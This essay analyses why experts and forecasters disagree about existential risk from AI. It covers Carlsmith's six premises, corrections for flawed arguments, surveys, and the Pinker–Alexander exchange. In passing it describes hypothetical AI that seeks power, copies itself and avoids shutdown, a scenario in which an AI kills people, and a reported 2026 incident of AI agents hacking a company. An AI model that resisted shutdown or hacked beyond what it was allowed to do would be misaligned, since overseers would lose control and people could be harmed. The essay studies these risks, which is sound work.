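| Safe systems much harder to build | 75% | 0.1% | 750 |
| Damage over $1 trillion | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Permanent loss of power | 95% | 0.5% | 190 |
| Existential catastrophe | 98% | 98% | 1 |
| Product | 44% | 0.00002% | about 2 million |

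The two people almost agree about whether powerful AI can be built, and they agree completely that losing control to it would be a catastrophe. Two premises account for a factor of more than 140,000 in their disagreement, and the other four together account for a factor of about 14. Evidence about how training shapes an AI's aims, or about how well people could resist the AI, might therefore narrow the disagreement a great deal, while a new benchmark result would narrow it very little.

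Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65 percent, but his own figures for the six premises give only 44 percent. He had raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a worry in his review. The premises therefore don't account for about a third of his estimate, and refuting one of them would not answer his whole case.

Wide uncertainty about a premise does not by itself raise or lower the combined probability. A reader who thinks the third premise is equally likely to deserve 10 or 80 percent should use the average, 45 percent, if that doubt is unrelated to doubts about the other premises. The uncertainty shows how much the estimate could change with better evidence, and so where to look for that evidence.

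### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

All these calculations assume that the argument contains the right premises and that nobody has made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to drop that assumption. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

An expert's calculation gives only the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw. If the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw is also one in a thousand, the overall risk is just over one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

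One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that the report is wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1 or 2 percent of the time, although they know that lives depend on it. Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model that applies it to the case, or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old would have been wrong even with perfect arithmetic, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

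In particle physics, such doubts can easily outweigh a tiny estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. Even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the reasoning was flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster in that case, the total would be 10⁻¹², or 10²⁸ times the physicist's figure. A safety argument for an earlier collider at Brookhaven needed about 30 steps, and the machine had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in it. The argument hadn't accounted for the fact that even if some planets do blow up, only people on surviving planets can count them, which makes our own survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The corrected estimate of the risk was still very low.

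Several independent arguments can reduce this kind of risk a great deal, because a single mistake would not defeat all of them. Physicists defending the Large Hadron Collider gave three such arguments. First, any black holes would evaporate. Second, if black holes did not evaporate, they probably could not lose their electric charge either, so cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that the Earth would have stopped, and the Earth has survived. Third, if both of those arguments failed, the survival of dense old stars would still show that the danger was negligible.

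Manhattan Project physicists faced the problem first. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would heat more air and ignite the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was extremely unlikely. The question resembles the one about k in a chain reaction, because the reaction can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. The calculations showed that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Teller and two colleagues set out the full argument in a report dated 1946, after the first bombs had exploded. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

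If the argument was sound, the chance of igniting the atmosphere was essentially zero, so the formula reduces to the chance that the argument was seriously flawed multiplied by the chance of ignition if it was. With invented figures of one in a thousand for each, the risk was one in a million. With one in a hundred for each, it was one in 10,000. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later denied that there had been any such chance. But if Compton did set that limit, whether the project met it depended on how far he trusted the physicists, which he could not work out from their equations.

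Los Alamos supplied evidence on that point eight years later, on 1 March 1954, when it exploded a hydrogen bomb in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers expected a yield of between 4 and 8 megatons, but it was 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing, and it produced much of the extra energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

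Suppose the designers' model gave a 1 percent chance of a yield above 8 megatons. Suppose also that there was a 5 percent chance that the model left out something important, and an even chance of such a yield if it did. The true risk was then 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.50, or about 3.5 percent, and most of it came from the model being wrong. A neglected source of energy, as in Castle Bravo, is the kind of mistake that could have made the atmosphere calculation wrong, and wider margins on the reactions the physicists had included might not have helped. Castle Bravo does not show that the atmosphere calculation was unsafe, since the physicists who made it were answering a different question and got the right answer.

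Ord and colleagues concentrate on very low estimates, but they note that the same reasoning lowers very high ones. Three arguments about AI can illustrate this with two invented figures. Each argument has an 80 percent chance of being sound, and if it is unsound, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 95% | 78% |
| 5% | 6% |
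| 0.00002% | 2% |

The middle estimate hardly changes. The high one falls by 17 percentage points, and the low one, which is Thorstad's product, becomes 100,000 times as large. Thorstad could fairly object that 10 percent is far too high a risk to assume when an argument for safety fails. But even at 0.01 percent, in line with the lowest of Freitas-Groff's estimates from past cases, the result is still about 100 times Thorstad's product.

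A very low estimate depends almost entirely on what the risk would be if the argument failed, but that figure barely affects a very high estimate, which depends mainly on how likely the argument is to be sound. Suppose Soares's argument makes ruin certain if it is sound, and the risk is 10 percent otherwise. To put the total risk above 90 percent, he has to be about 89 percent sure that the argument is sound. He does count the chance that his whole model is wrong among his reasons for hope. Still, 89 percent is a lot of confidence in an argument about machines that nobody has built, given that the designers of Castle Bravo missed a reaction in their own bomb.

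Carlsmith says he tried, roughly, to include his general doubts about this kind of argument in his six probabilities. A reader who applies the correction formula to his 5 percent may therefore be counting some of those doubts twice.

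## Which premises critics dispute when they grant powerful AI

Daniel Kokotajlo and David Thorstad almost agreed that people could build powerful AI, but disagreed enormously about its aims and its hold on power. Two reviewers are too few to show where people in general disagree, but larger groups have answered similar questions. In the two most detailed studies, the sceptics also accept that people could build powerful AI and dispute what would follow.

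### Four ways for humanity to survive

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the case for catastrophe to two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think at least one premise is false. The paper describes four ways that could happen.

| Survival story | What saves humanity | Premise that fails | Who relies on it or hopes for it |
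|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific obstacles stop AI from getting that far | AI becomes extremely powerful | People who expect present methods to run out |
| Cultural plateau | People ban the research | AI becomes extremely powerful | MIRI, as a hope |
| Alignment | AI's aims do not lead it to destroy people | Powerful AI destroys humanity | Thorstad, Belrose and Pope |
| Oversight | People detect and disable dangerous systems | Powerful AI destroys humanity | Narayanan and Kapoor |

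A critic doesn't have to choose one story. A critic who gives each of the four a 40 percent chance, assuming the ones above it have failed, gets a 13 percent risk of catastrophe (0.6⁴) without thinking any single story is likely.

The scheme does not clearly classify critics who expect AI to out-think people without having the means to overpower them. If "extremely powerful" includes having those means, these critics reject the premise about power even though they accept all the claims about capability. Many of the sceptics in the studies below hold some version of this view.

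### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that tried to find out why informed people disagree so much. In April and May 2023, the project brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 percent in the 2022 tournament. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

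The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, both groups could list the other side's best arguments much as that side would have put them, but their estimates hardly moved. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

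| Question | Sceptics' median | Worried group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Such AI exists by 2100, but people don't widely use it | 20.4% | 4% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad, by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
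| The same, within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups agree almost exactly on how likely AI is to surpass people at most mental work this century, but their estimates of the chance that it will cause an existential catastrophe differ by a factor of about 170.

That factor depends heavily on the wording. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years. AI could rule forever over a large and prosperous human population without meeting this definition. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* thought that the focus on extinction might be misleading and that extremely bad outcomes from AI might be five times as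 likely as extinction. With the broadest list of bad outcomes, the two groups differ by a factor of less than 5, but the gap in percentage points grows from 20 to 27.

Much of the remaining difference is about timing, because many sceptics think AI is dangerous but expect the danger to come later than the worried group does. The sceptics put 12 percent on a bad outcome between 2100 and 2200 and another 20 percent on the eight centuries after that, while the worried group put 3 percent and 1 percent on those periods.

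### What the two groups disagreed about

Rosenberg and colleagues found that most of the written argument concerned four claims: that AI will soon become far more capable than people, that its goals will give it a reason to kill everyone, that killing everyone will be feasible, and that society will respond badly.

The sceptics expected AI to surpass people in nearly all mental work by 2100, but not to become the main force in the world until 2450, and three of the eleven said it never would. They expected this delay because the last few percent of tasks might matter a great deal and still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. They also thought robots might lag behind software, AI might run short of useful training data, and societies might decide not to use it widely. The worried group thought AI would speed up its own development and could act in the physical world through people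 it paid or blackmailed.

The sceptics accepted that an AI might have goals that led it to kill people, but saw no strong reason to expect such goals rather than harmless ones. The forecasts suggest that this disagreement mattered a great deal. For extinction that people deliberately cause with AI, the sceptics' median was 0.03 percent and the other group's was 0.5 percent, a factor of about 17. The gap grew to a factor of 600 for extinction that an AI causes intentionally, with medians of 0.02 and 12 percent.

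Sceptics named particular places where people might survive an AI's attempt to kill everyone. One mentioned Iqaluit, a town of nearly 10,000 in the Canadian Arctic that can be reached only by air or sea. Another pointed out that about three quarters of the people in Papua New Guinea live off the land, so more than 7 million people would remain even if only they survived. The worried group replied that an AI might first reshape the world so that few people were out of reach, and that a mind cleverer than ours would think of methods we can't. The sceptics' examples are good evidence that extinction is hard to bring about, but they provide little reassurance about losing control of the world, because people could survive in remote places without governing it.

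One sceptic said that people respond to danger as an immune system does, more strongly as the threat grows. The worried group said that regulation usually comes after the first harm and pointed to the near misses of the Cold War. Yet six of the eleven worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of those six cited how seriously governments and the public were taking AI after the release of GPT-4. Worried participants had often said that particular policies would barely affect their estimates, so people may not know in advance what will persuade them.

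A more general dispute lay behind these four, about what to assume when nobody knows. In one call, a sceptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues refer to as Blake said that current safeguards didn't look sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time. Wesley, from the worried group, could not see how that led to a risk of about one in a thousand. Blake answered that the world is complicated and rarely follows anyone's theory. Wesley asked, "Why does the complexity save you?", meaning why people should nearly always come out well if events take a course that nobody predicted.

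That is a good question, but Wesley's starting point was no better supported. He argued that if you rearranged all the atoms in the universe at random, hardly any of the results would contain living people. But the actual future starts from a world of 8 billion people who want to stay alive. One of them assumed that things usually turn out fine, and the other that they turn out fine only if a lot goes right. These assumptions largely determined their forecasts, and neither could derive his from facts about AI.

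### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift their views on the risk by 2100. The crux they found that would most reduce the disagreement between the two groups was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance and the median worried participant 25 percent.

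For a typical pair, Blake and a worried participant called Yael, the answer would change little.

| | Now | If evaluators find these abilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yael's estimate of existential catastrophe | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake's estimate | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

A positive finding would widen the gap between them, but both thought a negative one more likely, and that would narrow it, mostly because Yael would worry less. When the two outcomes are weighted by their probability, the gap should shrink by about 5 percent.

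Part of the reason is that someone who sees a 20 percent chance of news that would raise their estimate to 1 percent must already have an estimate of at least 0.2 percent. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1 percent therefore can't expect to become much more worried, however open-minded they are.

The groups also trusted different people. The question that mattered most to the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. News that leading alignment researchers had halved their estimates would strongly affect the worried group, but the median sceptic would ignore it. Participants within each group disagreed about economic growth. Ten said that catastrophe would be more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, eight said it would be less likely, and four said the growth would make no difference.

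Some of the events on the list have since happened, at least in substance. AI has solved new mathematical problems, which seven of the eight worried participants who answered had said would increase their concern, while six of nine sceptics had said it would not affect theirs. But nine of eleven sceptics said they would worry more if developers tried to disable an expensive AI system because it had sought power. Seeking power here includes hacking on the system's own initiative, which OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026. If the sceptics' answers were sincere, that incident should concern them more than the mathematical results, though it meets only part of the condition.

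The project has limits. Rosenberg and colleagues chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap does not show how divided any larger population is. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the worried participants. The forecasts date from the weeks after GPT-4 came out. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030, but AI reached that level in 2025.

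The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that, despite those misses on AI, experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on the 38 questions with known answers.

### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's six premises

A second group of superforecasters judged each premise of Joe Carlsmith's argument separately, which makes it easier to see which premises they dispute. His *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* compares their final medians, from May 2023, with his original figures.

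| Premise (by 2070) | Superforecasters | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| People can build strategic, power-capable AI affordably | 80% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 90% | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 58% | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 65% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 5% | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% |
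| Overall estimate | 1% | 5% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about capability, incentives and the difficulty of making AI safe. Multiplied together, their probabilities for these premises give 42 percent, compared with his 21 percent. Their probabilities for the remaining premises give 0.5 percent, compared with his 25 percent. Compared with him, they thought a serious alignment problem was twice as likely, but that such a problem was about one-fiftieth as likely to end in catastrophe.

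These sceptics expected alignment to be hard, which suggests that they understood the problem, but they also expected people to stop misaligned systems before those systems took over. The largest single difference, a factor of 8, is over whether the damage would grow until people permanently lost power.

For Carlsmith, whether that loss would be a catastrophe is largely a question of philosophy or ethics, and he sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Some participants in the eight-week project said that AI replacing people as the main force in the world would not necessarily be bad. But if the superforecasters had accepted his estimate of 95 percent for this premise, the product of their six probabilities would have risen only from 0.2 to 0.5 percent.

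That product is also well below the 1 percent they gave when asked for the total. Multiplying a group's medians can give a different answer from any member's own calculation, and the long list of premises may also have lowered the product. In separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6 percent chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. These answers imply a risk of at least 2.4 percent, over a longer period. Estimates that depend this much on wording can show which premise people doubt, but not whether the risk is 0.2 or 2 percent.

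Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters' view, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and their record on distant questions was short. A participant in the 2022 tournament commented that most superforecasters there had barely engaged with the arguments. That may be true, but the sceptics who later spent 80 hours on the arguments didn't change their minds either.

### Surveys of researchers

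Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in 2024 and published the results in 2026. Most were academics who had presented papers at large conferences. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) uses these figures to argue that AI companies did not invent the danger to promote their products.

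The survey supports him on that, but a person's overall estimate of the risk does not show which premises they accept. Suppose one researcher is certain that powerful AI is coming and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster. Another thinks powerful AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster. Both would answer 10 percent. If powerful AI then arrived, the first researcher's estimate would stay at 10 percent, while the second's would rise to 50 percent.

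Combining extinction with disempowerment also hides a distinction that matters to many sceptics. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent but the chance of extinction at only 3 percent. Experts who choose to answer a survey about AI risk may be more interested in it than their colleagues. Knowing how engineers train AI also gives them no special insight into how governments would respond to an emergency. Alexander thinks the numbers would probably be higher today, which is plausible but a guess.

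A panel that answers repeatedly could do better. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's 2026 forecasts of when AGI would arrive, what would help or block it, and how METR's time horizons would grow. For the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists considered the chance that a catastrophe of any kind would kill more than a tenth of the world's population, and the chance that AI would directly cause such a catastrophe. They also forecast when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, which bears on the premise about society's response.

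The organisers can check whether people who come to expect AGI sooner also raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. If they don't, something other than doubts about capability was keeping their estimates low. The method suits observable events, so it will be less useful for predicting what AI systems would want.

*Why They Disagree* (December 2025) draws its evidence from public argument on the Lex Fridman podcast. It sorts the premises of "doomers" and "boomers" into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. In the case for AI risk, a definitional premise might concern what counts as superintelligence, a factual one what present systems can do, a causal one whether training produces harmful aims, and a moral one whether it would be bad for AI to replace us. The paper finds that the two sides disagree about existential risk mainly because of causal premises, in particular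 whether people design the behaviour of a complex system or it emerges without anyone choosing it, and that they disagree little about moral values.

The superforecasters' 40 percent for Carlsmith's last premise suggests that moral disagreement does exist, but it may not come up much on a podcast, where the host chooses the guests and most of them talk about what AI will do. The finding about design and emergence fits the other evidence better. People will expect engineers to correct a system's faults if they think engineers choose how it behaves, and will expect surprises if they think its behaviour emerges.

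### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that such debates reward clever put-downs and don't help anyone find the truth. He accepted that AI has real dangers but called most doom scenarios "preposterous". Alexander replied in October, and Pinker wrote a much longer essay in November. Much of the exchange is about who insulted whom, but they also disagree about several premises.

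Pinker's main complaint is that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks every intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. Alexander (2026) replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* with an argument that needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent". He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will exceed people.

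He also offers evidence that different abilities are correlated. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found a similar pattern in rats, other primates and birds. The AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

Comparing generations of AI may make this pattern look stronger than it is. Children's height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, AI's abilities have risen together partly because each generation had more computing power and data. Alexander's better point is that many skills improved without anyone specifically training them. But a single model can have very uneven abilities, as GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath and the freelance projects show.

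Intelligence has many parts, as Pinker says, but Alexander is right that this doesn't stop every part from improving. The argument for catastrophe requires AI to surpass people only in the abilities that bring power. AI's uneven abilities would protect us if it stayed weak at one of these, but Pinker's general point gives no reason to expect that.

Alexander's strongest criticism is of Pinker's record in predicting what AI can do. According to Alexander, Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failure to add one trophy to two. In 2023 he noted that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would improve exponentially. An internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. These errors are good reason to distrust Pinker's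 predictions about what AI will be unable to do, but they are much less relevant to his doubts about what goals it would have.

Pinker also argues that intelligence can't replace observation, because knowledge of the world comes only from looking at it and running experiments. Alexander's examples of progress (sums, a riddle, a theorem) don't answer this, since none of them required a new measurement. Pinker's claim is true, and it counts against stories in which a machine works out a deadly new technology overnight. But people have to run experiments too, so the need for them limits how fast AI can advance but doesn't show that it will stop at our level.

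Pinker and Alexander are closer than they sound on whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate. Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is different from wanting something, and that people want power because they evolved in competition with each other. This is very nearly Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which people on Alexander's side accept. They don't think an AI would need a lust for power to be dangerous. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes the grimmer ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped to write. In that ending, an AI covers the land with factories and solar panels, then kills people because they are in the way.

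An objection to the assumption that AI would want to dominate therefore does not apply to this scenario. But the scenario does not refute Pinker either, because it assumes the AI has a goal that requires endless factories. Critics dispute the premise that training would produce such a goal, and a story can't settle that dispute. The paperclip maximiser, the example Pinker singles out as preposterous, can't settle it either, because it illustrates only that such a mind is possible.

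They also disagree about how likely extinction is. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three, without giving a date. He adds that this is higher than a prediction market's odds of Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Pinker's criticism of the missing date is fair. The comparison with Rubio mostly shows how differently people arrive at the two figures. Many bettors set the market's price and will learn in 2028 who was right, whereas nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct.

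Alexander's figure still shows how seriously he takes the risk and what he would give up to reduce it. Somebody who gave one in a million would make different choices. But events can't confirm the figure, so its support has to come from the premises. Pinker wrote in September that bets should be about "verifiable predictions", which suggests that a bet would be more useful than a debate. The two could bet on whether AI will discover a new physical law from raw data by 2028, or whether the same unwanted aim will turn up in unrelated tests of one model. Either result would bear on something they disagree about.

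### The disputed premises in order

Critics who grant powerful AI disagree most with the premise that it would permanently overcome people's defences. The superforecasters differed most from Carlsmith on this premise, and two of the four main disputes in the eight-week project were about it. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject it. These critics expect AI to cause serious harm at times, but they expect people to contain it.

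The premise that AI would have sufficiently harmful aims comes next. Thorstad would rank it first, and the sceptics in the eight-week project saw little reason to expect AI to have goals that would lead it to kill everyone. It ranks lower overall because the superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises thought safe AI would be harder to build than he did. A critic can accept that training often goes wrong and still doubt that it would go wrong in the way a takeover requires.

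The third disputed premise is speed. The sceptics' 405-year delay in AI becoming the main force in the world greatly lowers their estimates for this century, but has much less effect on their estimates for the next thousand years. Events since 2023 have affected this dispute the most. Some sceptics expected AI to remain more like a tool than an agent, but companies now hand whole projects to AI agents. The sceptics' points about robots, adoption and the last few tasks have held up better.

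The last premise is that a permanent loss of control would be a catastrophe. The superforecasters' estimate for this premise differed from Carlsmith's by a factor of only 2.4, and no experiment on AI could settle whether it is true.

Critics who doubt the capability itself are a small, separate group in these samples. Even the sceptics in the eight-week project gave a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass people at most mental work by 2100. Pinker belongs partly to this group, because he doubts that "superintelligence" is a coherent concept, and partly to the critics who dispute premises about AI's aims. The results of 2026 are strong evidence against his doubts about capability, but they give critics who had already allowed for such results almost no reason to change their minds.
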